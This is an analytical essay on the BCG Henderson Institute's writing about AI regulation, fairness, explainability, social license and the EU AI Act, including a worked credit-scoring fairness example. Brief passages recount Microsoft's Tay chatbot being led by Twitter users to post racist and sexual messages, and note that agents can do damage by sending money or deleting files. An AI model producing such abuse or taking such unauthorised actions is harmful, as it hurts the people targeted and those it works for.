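# BCG Henderson Institute writing on AI regulation, responsible AI and geopolitics

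## The institute, its authors and the rules expected in 2021

The BCG Henderson Institute (BHI) is the strategy think tank of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a consulting firm with offices in more than 50 countries. From 2021, its authors wrote several articles advising companies on how to prepare for laws on artificial intelligence and win public acceptance for the AI they use. Later articles discussed how most of the world's AI comes from the United States and China. The institute is named after Bruce Henderson, who founded BCG in 1963 and devised the growth-share matrix, a chart for deciding which of a company's businesses deserve investment.

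The BCG Henderson Institute (BHI) says it grew out of a Strategy Institute that the BCG partner Bolko von Oetinger set up in 1998. BCG merged it with a fellowship programme and a new centre for macroeconomics, and launched the combined institute on 30 April 2015, which would have been Henderson's hundredth birthday. BHI is part of the firm and lacks the independence of a university department. A group of senior BCG leaders sets its research priorities and guides its main projects. Consultants from BCG's offices, called "ambassadors", do much of the work and typically spend a year there. According to BCG (2024), BHI produces more than 150 publications a year for senior executives. It also reaches them through outside outlets such as Harvard Business Review, MIT Sloan Management Review and Fortune.

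The main pieces on regulation, public acceptance and geopolitics came out in this order:

- September 2021: François Candelon, Rodolphe Charme di Carlo, Midas De Bondt and Theodoros Evgeniou publish *AI Regulation Is Coming* in Harvard Business Review. It covers unfair outcomes, decisions that are hard to explain, and systems that keep learning in use.
- 3 September 2021: Candelon and Evgeniou (2021), in *With A.I., business leaders must prioritize safety over speed*, carry the argument to readers of Fortune.
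- About October 2021: Candelon, Charme di Carlo and colleagues, in *What companies can do to prepare for AI regulations*, condense it for The Edge Singapore.
- 2021: Candelon, di Carlo and Mills (2021), in *AI-at-Scale Hinges on Gaining a 'Social License'*, argue in MIT Sloan Management Review that companies need public acceptance for their AI as well as legal permission.
- 4 February 2022: Candelon, Charme di Carlo and Mills (2022), in *Society won't trust A.I. until business earns that trust*, take up the same theme in Fortune.
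- 22 February 2022: Candelon, Charme di Carlo and Mills (2022), in *Why AI Needs a Social License*, set it out at length for BHI.
- 2023: Rulf, Candelon and colleagues, in *Why AI Regulation Is an Opportunity for CEOs*, recommend four actions while the EU is still negotiating its AI law.
- 2024: BCG Henderson Institute's *Exploring New Frontiers In Technology Regulation* summarises a dinner discussion among academics, executives and officials.
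- 9 December 2024: Lang, Zhukov and colleagues (2024), in *How CEOs Can Navigate the New Geopolitics of GenAI*, look at who supplies generative AI and at the "middle powers" that might compete with the US and China.
- 13 March 2026: Candelon, Evgeniou and Ramge (2026), in *Europe's second chance on AI*, argue that Europe can still do well in industrial and scientific AI. Candelon had left BHI by then.
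- 30 June 2026: BCG (2026) updates the 2024 analysis of the American and Chinese lead.
- 2026: in a separate report, BCG (2026) calls full national ownership of AI an illusion and recommends resilience instead.

Most of the executives these pieces address run companies that use AI, and the examples come from such companies. Candelon and Evgeniou open with the Apple Card, whose customers complained in 2019 that it gave wives lower credit limits than husbands. Candelon and colleagues discuss software at the delivery company DHL that decides which pallets are fragile and should go on top. Banks and logistics firms will recognise these problems, but the pieces contain much less that applies to laboratories training the most powerful models. The 2024 dinner report does mention that AI tools for designing proteins could also help someone make a pathogen.

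### The authors and their interests

Candelon led BHI when the series began, and the institute lists him as its global director from 2019 to 2024. He was a senior partner in BCG's Paris office, led the institute's technology research and wrote a monthly Fortune column on AI. Charme di Carlo, a partner in Paris, and De Bondt, a project leader in Brussels, were also BCG consultants. Fortune's author page for Charme di Carlo lists a December 2020 column he wrote with Candelon on how Europe was missing out on AI, a concern Candelon returned to in his 2026 column.

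Evgeniou came from outside the firm, but OECD's *Theodoros Evgeniou* lists him as an adviser to BHI, and he was one of the fifteen participants at the 2024 dinner. According to INSEAD's *Theodoros Evgeniou*, he has been on the business school's faculty since 2001 and has worked on machine learning for almost 30 years. Steven Mills of BCG joined Candelon and Charme di Carlo for the social license articles. Kirsten Rulf, a BCG partner and associate director, led the 2023 article, working with Candelon and three BHI ambassadors.

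In June 2024 BCG appointed Nikolaus Lang to succeed Candelon. For an event that month, INSEAD's *Global AI Leaders Series* lists Candelon under Seven2, the private equity firm where he is now a partner. Lang, based in Munich, had advised BCG's clients on geopolitics and trade, and under him the writing moved from what regulators might demand to where a company's AI comes from. The change of leader can't fully explain this shift, because Fortune's *François Candelon* shows that Candelon was already writing about data sharing "in a fragmenting world" on 7 June 2024, three days before BCG announced his successor. Lang's co-authors on the 2024 report included Leonid Zhukov and David Zuluaga Martínez, who also worked on both 2026 reports. Lang now leads the institute's geopolitics team and Greg Emerson its technology and AI team, according to BCG's *Our Latest Insights*, which uses the shorter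 name BCG Institute.

The same people publish in several capacities, so it is easy to credit the BCG Henderson Institute (BHI) with too much. BHI lists the 2021 social license article among its own publications, although MIT Sloan Management Review printed it, and does the same with the 2023 article on regulation. BHI and BCG's Center for Geopolitics jointly produced the 2024 geopolitics report (BCG, 2024). Other BCG work on the same subjects has no connection to BHI. *How AI Sovereignty Is Reshaping Europe's Technology Strategy*, for instance, reports a survey of European companies that BCG ran with the data company Statista in April and May 2026.

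Candelon's later columns are the hardest to classify as the institute's work or his own. Fortune's *François Candelon* lists one from May 2025 on how new digital borders affect a company's technology. He wrote it with Zhukov, Zuluaga Martínez and Etienne Cavin. His three co-authors had all worked on BHI's geopolitics report five months earlier, and the column's ideas overlap with the report's. But Candelon was no longer at the institute, and Fortune attributes the opinions in its commentary pieces to their authors alone.

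BCG sells advice on the problems that these articles describe. *Responsible AI Belongs on the CEO Agenda*, a piece from the wider firm, urges companies to treat coming regulation as an opportunity, and the BHI article of 2023 has the same message in its title. When BCG appointed Lang, its chief executive said that BHI would work more closely with the firm's industry and functional practices. Evgeniou has a separate stake as co-founder of Tremau, whose software helps clients comply with digital regulations. The March 2026 column, whose lead author works in private equity, tells investors, including those in private equity, that European AI could bring them "outsized returns". These interests don't make the advice wrong, but the central claim, that companies gain by preparing early, needs support from people who don't earn fees from the preparation.

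### The rules in prospect

Few people in 2021 doubted that some regulation of AI was coming. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2021), writing for companies' chief legal officers, quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying there was "no question in my mind" that AI needed regulating, and concluded that only the timing and form remained open. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, addressed governments in Global Government Forum's *AI regulation is coming. Here's how governments can get it right* (2021), which listed proposals made that year by the European Commission, China's internet regulator and the White House science office.

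The rules companies already had to obey were mostly data laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs how organisations may use personal data, and national authorities enforce it with fines. In September 2021 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined WhatsApp €225 million. Candelon and colleagues noted that this was the largest fine the Irish regulator had imposed and the second-highest under the GDPR, and they called data laws "the tip of the iceberg" of the technology regulation to come. Larger fines followed, and by 2023 Rulf and colleagues opened with a $1.3 billion fine on Meta for moving European users' data to the United States.

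BHI's authors also concluded from the GDPR that a law can determine which markets a company serves at all. Candelon and Evgeniou cited Uber Entertainment, a game developer that chose to stay out of the EU after the law took effect. One small company is weak evidence for a claim about global strategy. The same column calls the GDPR the "General Data Privacy Regulation" and dates it to 2019, and the BHI social license article dates the EU's AI proposal to May 2021, a month late. No argument depends on these errors, but the legal texts are a safer source for such details.

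The GDPR covers AI only where personal data are involved. For AI as such, the European Commission outlined a framework in a white paper in 2020 and followed it in April 2021 with a proposal for a law, which became the EU AI Act. The proposal sorted AI by the risk of each use, so one technique could be free of new duties in one product and subject to heavy ones in another. A summary for companies by a rival consulting firm, McKinsey's *What the draft European Union AI regulations mean for business*, has three categories, because it treats limited and minimal risk as one. Separating those two gives the four tiers in common use:

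| Risk tier | Treatment in the 2021 proposal | Example of a use |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | A ban | A government's scoring of citizens by their social behaviour |
| High | Requirements to meet before the system goes on the market | Software that rates a consumer's creditworthiness |
| Limited | A duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | A customer-service chatbot |
| Minimal | No new duties | A spam filter |

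The high-risk tier mattered most to BHI's readers because it covered lending and hiring, which are ordinary business activities, and the required check before release (the "conformity assessment") would take time and money. McKinsey pointed out that the EU would review the list every year, so a product could later move up from a lower tier. Even a tool that seems low-risk may fall into the high-risk tier. Rulf and colleagues imagined a bank that wants generative AI to save its advisers some data entry by summarising each client relationship and suggesting talking points. They judged that the tool would probably count as high-risk, since it might discriminate when advising on clients' creditworthiness.

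The United States had no comparable bill in prospect, and the pressure on companies there came from an old law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act. In spring 2021 the FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, issued guidance on AI. Candelon and colleagues report its two main points, that using an algorithm that results in discrimination could break the Act and that companies should not mislead people when they gather data to train one. The agency added that "if you don't hold yourself accountable, the FTC may do it for you." Such guidance explains how the regulator interprets companies' existing duties and creates no new ones. This made the American risk harder to plan for than the European one, since companies had no list of high-risk uses to check a product against.

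China moved faster than either. In August 2021 it passed its first comprehensive data protection law, the Personal Information Protection Law, which Candelon and colleagues called a game-changer for companies with data or business in the country. Rulf and colleagues later explained that the law applies to any company that handles personal data in order to sell goods or services to people in China, wherever the company is located. China was also placing legal responsibilities on the owners of algorithms in web search, online shopping and short video, and its internet regulator published draft rules for algorithmic systems that August.

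A company selling in all three places therefore faced a detailed proposal years from taking effect, a warning under existing law, and a new statute alongside a drafting process that was still under way. Candelon and Evgeniou told such companies to ask how far to adapt their products to each country's rules, and whether to keep serving every market.

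## Fairness, explanation and systems that keep learning

BHI gave companies preparing for these rules a simple scheme of three risks. AI may treat people unfairly, nobody may be able to explain its decisions, and a system that keeps learning may behave differently next month. Candelon and colleagues presented each risk as a trade-off, in which a company can make its AI fairer, easier to explain or more stable, but will spend more money, lose accuracy or miss out on improvement. They first set out the scheme in Harvard Business Review, and the details here come from the separate articles in The Edge Singapore and Fortune.

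### Unfair outcomes

The Apple Card was the leading example in Fortune. In November 2019 a Danish customer tweeted that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they had supplied the same financial information and her credit score was higher. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported the same experience. Candelon and Evgeniou thought the problem might have affected tens of thousands of women, but offered only the number of cardholders (about 3.1 million) in support. New York's financial regulator investigated and cleared Apple of sex discrimination. They added that the company had by then quietly raised wives' limits to match their husbands'.

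So the case ended without a finding of unfairness, but part of the problem was that nobody could explain the limits. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* repeats the Apple staff's reported reply to a complaint: "It's just the algorithm."

The example in The Edge Singapore fits the scheme less well. Candelon and colleagues cite a study in the Journal of General Internal Medicine, which found that software used by prominent hospitals to prioritise patients for kidney transplants discriminated against Black patients. They say such problems mostly come from biased training data, but the study almost certainly concerned a fixed medical formula. Doctors estimated kidney function from a blood test and the patient's age, sex and race, and the standard equation raised the result by about 16% for Black patients. This made their kidneys appear healthier, which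 could delay their placement on the transplant list. Researchers had fitted the equation to patient data, but the race adjustment was visible in the formula and the software only applied it. In September 2021, the month of the Harvard Business Review article, two American kidney organisations recommended an equation without race. A company that searched only its training data for bias would miss a problem like this, which anyone could find by reading the formula.

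Candelon and colleagues tell companies to weigh four factors before they hand a decision to AI:

- **Impact of outcomes.** Where a decision seriously affects someone's life, a company may do better to avoid AI or to add human judgment. It should also ask whether its own staff decide more fairly than the algorithm does.
- **Nature and scope of decisions.** People trust software with tasks that seem mechanical, such as optimising a timetable, and prefer a human where the decision seems subjective.
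- **Operational complexity.** An algorithm that is fair on average may be unfair in one country. Adjusting it for each market costs money, and some markets may stop being worth serving.
- **Governance capability.** Stricter rules call for audits, documentation, monitoring and impact assessments, and a company needs people and tools for all of them. The American mortgage company Freddie Mac had already appointed AI ethics officers.

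These are sensible questions to ask about a project, though the second is about public trust, and people can trust an unfair system. None of the four defines a fair result for a company. The authors accept that no agreed definition exists, and a small calculation shows why agreement is hard to reach.

Suppose a lender uses a model to flag applicants who are likely to default, and refuses everyone it flags. The model seems to work equally well for two groups, because in each, 80% of its flags are correct and it catches 80% of the defaulters. The only difference between the groups is that half of group A would default, compared with a fifth of group B.

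| Per 100 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Defaulters the model flags | 40 | 16 |
| Good borrowers the model flags | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Good borrowers in the group | 50 | 80 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 20% | 5% |

A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be turned away as one in group B. This isn't a bug in the model. If *p* is the share of a group that would default, *c* the share of defaulters the model catches and *v* the share of its flags that are correct, then the share of good borrowers it refuses is

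*c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

With *c* and *v* both at 80%, that comes to 0.2 × *p*/(1 − *p*). The result differs between groups whenever their default rates differ, unless the model makes no false flags or catches no defaulters. The lender could lower group A's result to 5% by flagging fewer people, but if 80% of its flags are still correct, it will catch only 20% of the group's defaulters.

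Other measures of fairness produce different results. Candelon and colleagues mention that Amazon was experimenting with "conditional demographic disparity", which compares a group's share of refusals with its share of approvals among applicants who are alike in some relevant respect. Without that last condition, and with groups of equal size, group A in this example receives 71% of the refusals and 38% of the approvals. A lender therefore has to decide which mistakes matter most and who should bear them. Better data may narrow the gap, but the lender will still have to make that decision. Candelon and colleagues note that regulators have mostly fallen back on ordinary anti-discrimination law.

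### Explaining decisions

Candelon and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which describe the rules behind everything a system produces, from local explanations, which give the reasons for one result, such as a refused loan. A local explanation can be a what-if statement identifying which of the customer's characteristics would have changed the decision if they had been different.

Their main example is MYbank, which belongs to Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. The bank approves small business loans in under three minutes with no human involvement, using more than 3,000 inputs from across Alibaba's businesses. The authors conclude that it is "practically impossible" to explain clearly how the system reaches a specific assessment, let alone how the system works as a whole. Candelon and Evgeniou add that Ant may be unable to use the system in countries that demand more explanation.

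The claim about specific assessments doesn't follow from their own definition. A bank can change one or two of an applicant's figures, rerun the model and see whether the answer flips. This works with 3,000 inputs as well as with 30. The hard part is choosing which few of the thousands of possible changes would mean something to the applicant.

Both articles also assume that the most accurate systems are usually the hardest to explain. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) had already called this trade-off a myth for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or income. In her experience, simple and complex methods perform about equally well once such data is carefully prepared. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance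 of the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from seeing what a model was doing and then correcting the data.

Rudin's best-known comparison involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate on data from one Florida county. COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it without any standard machine-learning method, so the comparison can't show how much accuracy a bank would lose by giving up a modern machine-learning model.

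Evgeniou later helped to run a broader test, which compared simple and opaque models on 90 datasets. The best opaque model outperformed the best simple one on 69% of them, usually by a small margin but in a few cases by a large one. INSEAD Knowledge reported that a simple model could replace an opaque one "without sacrificing accuracy" on almost 70% of the datasets, which is right only if small losses are ignored. The simple models came close most of the time, even though they had no more than about seven rules, branches or coefficients.

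The study also left out gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that these generally outperform deep neural networks on tables, so the true gap may be wider. The same paper presents additive models as a compromise. These calculate a separate effect for each input and add the effects up. They are competitive with neural networks on tables, especially small ones, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on complex combinations of inputs.

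The choice of simple model matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The methods ranked in a fairly predictable order when predicting numbers, but not when sorting cases into classes, as a lender does when it separates likely defaulters from other borrowers. A lender would therefore have to try several methods on its own data.

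Evidence from lending also weakens the 2021 premise. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) used loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, to build a transparent model that needed only a small subset of the inputs and performed comparably to a black box using all of them. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that logistic regression, a decades-old method that gives each input a visible weight, is still the standard in regulated consumer lending.

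An ordinary bank often loses little accuracy by using an explainable model, and the loss is worth measuring before assuming it is large. MYbank may be different, since none of these tests used data resembling its 3,000 inputs from one company's platform. Rudin suggested that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. A regulator would learn far more about MYbank from that figure than from the number of inputs.

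Keeping a black-box model and explaining its decisions afterwards also has problems. Rudin pointed out that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and nobody knows which. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* notes that small changes in the data can materially alter these explanations. To explain a low score, a bank has to compare the applicant with other people, usually applicants who passed. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows that the leading reason for a refusal can change with the comparison group, even when the applicant's record and the model stay the same. Two banks with the same model could therefore give the same person different but defensible reasons.

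### The right to an explanation in EU law

Candelon and colleagues wrote that the GDPR "already describes" a right to "obtain an explanation of the decision reached" by algorithms. The quoted right comes from recital 71. Recitals introduce an EU law and help courts interpret its articles, but they create no rights on their own. Article 22(3), which binds companies, entitles a person to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision, but it doesn't mention explanation. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions but doesn't specify how much. It was therefore debatable in 2021 whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. Rudin had also found it unclear whether an explanation would have to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

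The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too weak. The information the agency then gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The Court held that Article 15 gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision was reached.

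It also said the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so a plausible account of a different calculation is not enough. The person must be able to understand the explanation, so the company can't just hand over a complex formula, nor can it refuse to explain because the system is complex. The national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims trade secrets, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule against access in such cases.

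The right covers decisions that are fully automated and seriously affect someone. A lender can't easily avoid it by buying credit scores from another company. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* cites a 2023 ruling on the German agency SCHUFA that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The 2021 prediction that European law would press companies to explain themselves was right, and the pressure has grown. Beau (2025), first deputy governor of the Banque de France, lists explainability and fairness among the new risks that AI brings to finance. But the ruling doesn't require a global explanation or ban opaque models. As far as this right is concerned, a system like MYbank's could operate in the EU if its owner could produce local explanations that were clear and true. Truth would be the harder requirement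 to meet, because credit research has found unstable explanations.

### Systems that keep learning

A locked system stays as it was when the company released it. A continuously learning system updates itself from new data while in use, so the same application could succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Candelon and Evgeniou give Tay as a warning, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who wrote to it in 2016 and soon produced abuse. Their other example, Amazon's résumé-screening tool, doesn't really belong here, because it learned to favor men from data on past applications, and a locked system can do that too.

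Candelon and colleagues advise companies to consider locking their algorithms when the stakes are high. They say the drawback is that the system stops improving. This overstates the drawback, because a company can collect new data, retrain the model, test it and release a new locked version. The system improves more slowly this way, and the company has to pay for each round of testing.

Versions that diverge by market are a harder problem. A lender that lets its model learn separately in France, Brazil and Japan soon has three models. Each needs its own fairness tests and records, and a fault that the French team fixes may persist in Japan. Yet local learning can also help, since a model trained on data pooled from all markets may serve an unusual market badly. The authors see both sides and offer no rule for choosing. A reasonable one would be to let versions diverge only where the company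 can test each one.

Candelon and Evgeniou supported their caution by claiming that, in medicine, American regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "approve only algorithms that don't evolve during their use." This roughly matched practice in 2021, but the FDA had already proposed in April 2019 that manufacturers could submit a plan for future changes along with a device. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the details, and the agency issued the current version in August 2025.

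In a plan, the manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one (including the results required before release), and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application.

The guidance covers continuous learning, where software makes the changes automatically. The FDA says it "will consider" plans of this kind, but does not say it has approved one. It suggests that manufacturers set guardrails limiting how far automatic updates can go. It also recommends that they say whether a change will be the same on every device or vary between devices, and which local conditions would justify a local version. Companies outside medicine could copy this approach by deciding in advance what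 may change, by how much, and which tests a change must pass first, rather than freezing a system or letting it drift.

This would also make the vaguest part of the 2021 advice more concrete. Candelon and Evgeniou told companies to set up "sentinel processes" to monitor all their AI systems and keep them fair, safe and robust. Candelon and colleagues also wanted "sentinel" roles, and thought chief risk officers might keep algorithms within authorised risk ranges. Neither article says who sets the ranges, how often anyone checks, or who can switch a system off. Without those details, a sentinel can see a model go wrong and have no duty to act.

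### General-purpose models and agents

The authors wrote more than a year before ChatGPT's release, about systems that each made one kind of decision. A company today may use a single general-purpose model to answer customers, summarise contracts and screen job applicants. The advice to start from the impact of outcomes still works if the company applies it to each use separately. The fairness calculation also still works when the model is sorting people and someone later learns who defaulted or did well in the job. But open-ended conversation often has no agreed right answer to count errors against.

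AI decisions are harder to explain than they were in 2021. INSEAD Knowledge strongly favors simple models but accepts that a black box may be the only feasible option for generative AI. A company can still run what-if tests on a language model that screens applicants, changing one fact in an application and comparing the results. It would need to repeat each test many times because the same request can produce different answers. Asking the model for its reasons is easier, but the reply is also generated text and may not describe what led to the decision. For loans and hiring, a company could use the language model to extract facts from documents and a small model that people can read to make the decision.

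The choice between locked and learning systems has also become less clear-cut. Most general-purpose models don't retrain themselves during a conversation, so they are locked in the 2021 sense. But their behaviour can still change when the supplier replaces the model, or when the company using it edits its instructions, connects new documents or lets it keep notes from earlier sessions. The company often doesn't control the most important of these changes, but it can keep a fixed set of test cases and run them before accepting a new version.

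The scheme is least suited to agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. All three risks concern the quality of a decision, but an agent whose decisions are fair and well explained can still do damage by sending money, deleting files or entering a system it shouldn't. Monitoring is the most applicable part of the 2021 advice, but checking a sample of outputs once a month will come too late. The company needs to limit what the agent can reach, record what it does, and give someone the authority to stop it while it is running.

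## Social license and advice on preparing for regulation

In a February 2022 BHI article, Candelon and colleagues argued that companies need a "social license" to use AI, because people may object to a company using AI at all, even if it keeps the AI fair, explains its decisions and controls what it does. They meant a shared public belief that a company is entitled to use AI for a particular purpose in a particular market.

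No office issues a social license, and a company can't grant one to itself. The authors distinguish it from a legal license, which consists of permits and statutory duties, and from an economic license, which comes from shareholders and executives. It also differs from responsible AI, which they describe as mainly a way to manage technical failings, and which a company can practice without asking anyone outside whether the system should exist.

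The term "social license" comes from mining. Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian firm Placer Dome, may have coined it at a World Bank meeting in 1997, after a dam at one of the firm's mines in the Philippines collapsed and buried a village in toxic mud. He warned that communities would readily shut down a mine they no longer accepted.

### Public failures as evidence

The authors argue that responsible AI principles can't be enough, because many companies already follow them and still cause public scandals. They support this mostly with three cases.

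Microsoft had trained its chatbot Tay to avoid certain subjects, such as Black Lives Matter. Twitter users found that it would repeat whatever they told it to, and got it to post racist and sexual messages. Microsoft shut it down in under 16 hours, after more than 100,000 tweets.

Amazon began building its hiring tool in 2014. It made 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them to recognize some 50,000 terms from a decade of applications, most of which came from men. The tool marked down résumés containing words like "women's", as in "women's college". Engineers corrected this but couldn't guarantee that the tool wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and Amazon had abandoned it by 2016.

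Clearview AI matched faces against more than three billion images from the internet and sold the service to police forces, companies and universities. The New York Times exposed it in January 2020. Twitter then demanded that the company stop and delete the images, and YouTube and Facebook followed.

None of these cases involved society rejecting AI that a company had developed responsibly. Microsoft hadn't prepared Tay for users who set out to corrupt it. Amazon's tool was unfair, and the company dropped it about two years before Reuters made the story public. The authors point out that Amazon belongs to the Partnership on AI, which promotes good practice, but Amazon and other companies founded that body only in September 2016. Clearview took people's photographs without permission, and the authors' own definition of responsible AI includes privacy. They also cite 1,200 AI failures from the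 AI Incident Database, but that database collects news reports, often several about one incident, and the total doesn't show which companies had followed the principles.

In a better example from the Fortune column, Candelon and colleagues describe how Apple and Google designed contact-tracing technology around privacy during the COVID-19 pandemic. The technology worked as intended, but the apps failed in the United States because people didn't trust companies and governments with their data. However, a contact-tracing app is nearly useless unless many people choose to install it, whereas a bank can score loan applicants without such cooperation. The example therefore supports a narrower claim, that companies need acceptance when people can choose not to use a product.

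### How a company is supposed to win acceptance

The license has three "pillars". *Responsibility* requires that people see the AI as fair and transparent. *Benefit* requires that they believe its advantages at least match its drawbacks, for individuals and society as well as for the company. The *social contract* is their trust that the company will handle data properly and answer for its AI's decisions. The authors thought self-driving cars lacked this trust, partly because nobody knew who would be liable for a crash.

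Their test of fairness is weak. They say a recruitment system should give the same score to candidates who give the same answers. Amazon's tool could have passed this test by marking down every résumé containing the word "women's" by the same amount.

The authors also propose a rule for balancing what different groups want. The *threshold* for each pillar is the least that the least influential stakeholders will accept, and the *ceiling* is the most that the most influential ones hope for. At DHL, where software decides how to stack pallets, employees needed it to assist them without replacing them (the threshold), while shareholders wanted the highest possible return (the ceiling). The software did worse than experienced staff at first, but it later improved, prevented damage to pallets and made the work faster. Employees gave it what the authors call "grudging acceptance".

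This is useful for introducing software to a workforce, but it is a strange account of society's consent, because the weakest group gets only its minimum while the strongest group's hopes become the goal. Shareholders also get a second say, although they already grant the economic license.

The article then recommends seven steps:

1. Tell each group about the costs and risks as well as the benefits.
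2. Work with outside experts to make the AI explainable.
3. Build in ways for people to override it.
4. Decide early how much legal, financial, reputational and physical risk to take.
5. Plan for the jobs that will change or disappear, and retrain people.
6. Teach employees and the public about AI.
7. Help governments design rules and cushion the effects on society.

In March 2020, a British online grocer's security software mistook a rush of pandemic shoppers for an attack and shut down the website, which shows why people need to be able to override such systems. The evidence for teaching employees about AI is weaker. In a 2020 survey by BCG and MIT, 67% of employees who didn't understand AI distrusted its decisions, compared with 23% of those who did. Understanding AI may create trust, but people who already trust it may also be more willing to learn about it.

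### Who can refuse

People who live near a mine can refuse it a social license by blocking the road, but it is much less clear who would grant or refuse one for a credit model. Candelon and colleagues call for the approval of "society" in one place and of "all its stakeholders" in another. They don't explain how a company would learn that it had lost the license.

Public refusal is sometimes unmistakable, as in August 2020, when the British government used an algorithm to set grades for school-leavers who couldn't sit their exams, then abandoned the results within days because of protests. The authors blame a lack of transparency, but England's exam regulator had published a technical report of more than 300 pages. Many students were angry that their school's past results had pulled down their own grades.

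The authors believed that public outrage had kept Clearview's software out of use during the pandemic, yet the company went on selling to American police forces. Legal limits did more to restrain it. A 2022 settlement barred it from selling its face database to most private companies in the United States, several European data protection authorities fined it, and the EU AI Act bans companies from building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images. Public anger probably helped bring these measures about, but it didn't close the company. Even a local vote against a project may not stop it. Fortune reported in May 2026 that a Michigan farm town had voted down a giant data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, and that construction began weeks later.

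The biggest problem for the theory is that many people use AI without trusting it. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of these, 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Companies can evidently deploy AI at scale without general trust, so the BHI article's claim that they have "no option but to acquire a social license" is too strong.

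A weaker version of the social license argument still holds. The license is supposed to cover one purpose at a time, so someone who drafts letters with a chatbot hasn't agreed to let software judge a mortgage application. A loan applicant often has no way to opt out, so distrust may surface later as complaints, lawsuits or support for stricter laws. In the same survey, 70% of respondents thought AI needed regulating. A company could make the idea testable by deciding before launch whose refusal would stop a system and what level of complaints would lead the company to withdraw it.

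Legal uncertainty may matter more to businesses than public distrust. According to ESCP Business School's *Can Europe regulate AI without falling behind?* (2026), only about one in five EU businesses use AI. Philip Meissner, a professor at the school, attributes part of the hesitation to confusion about what the EU's rules allow.

### The four actions of 2023

To help companies with that confusion, Rulf and colleagues had recommended four actions, starting with a single compliance framework. The EU's laws on AI, data and online platforms overlap and refer to one another, so they advised companies to merge the requirements into one list and check each new product against it, using software where possible. They admitted that this takes a significant investment at the start. They promised savings later but gave no figures.

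A global company then adds regional branches where laws conflict, under a central committee led by a chief AI ethics officer. There is a real conflict if, for example, one region requires a company to keep customer data for a set period and another lets customers delete it at any time. The paper's other example is less convincing. It contrasts the EU's Digital Services Act, which obliges platforms to deal with illegal content, with Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. A company needs a separate branch only where obeying one law means breaking another, and Section 230 leaves platforms largely free to moderate as they like, so they can generally follow the European rules in both places.

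The other two actions are to join regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision, and to share expertise with the officials who write the rules. Britain, Norway and France were already piloting sandboxes for data protection in 2023, and the AI Act was going to add more. Those have been slow to arrive. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives August 2027 as the deadline for every member state to have one running.

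### The bank example and the Act as adopted

The 2023 article describes a bank that wanted AI to write client summaries and talking points for its advisers. This example shows how well BHI foresaw the final law. Rulf and colleagues expected the tool to be high-risk and wrote that the bank would need "a certification from the EU before launching the technology".

In lending, the Act's high-risk category covers AI intended to assess the creditworthiness of individuals or give them a credit score. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists examples, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains the Commission's narrow reading of the exception for fraud detection. Together they give a bank this guide:

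| Use of AI | High-risk as a credit use? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes |
| Producing credit scores for another company's lending decisions | Yes |
| Sorting customers to send them tailored information or offers | No, unless the result feeds into a credit assessment |
| Helping an applicant fill in the form | No |
| Watching existing loans for signs of default | No, if that is the only purpose |
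| Valuing a house or other collateral | No, if that is the only purpose |
| Detecting fraud | No, if that is the main purpose |
| Checking for money laundering | Often no, but the fraud exception doesn't apply |

The bank's summaries and talking points most resemble tailored information, so the tool is probably not high-risk, provided nobody intends it to help judge whether a client can repay. If it does assess creditworthiness, Rulf and colleagues were right to call it high-risk. A version for corporate clients would fall outside the credit category, which covers only natural persons. The bank therefore has to decide what the tool is for before it can know its duties, and then make sure advisers use it only for that purpose.

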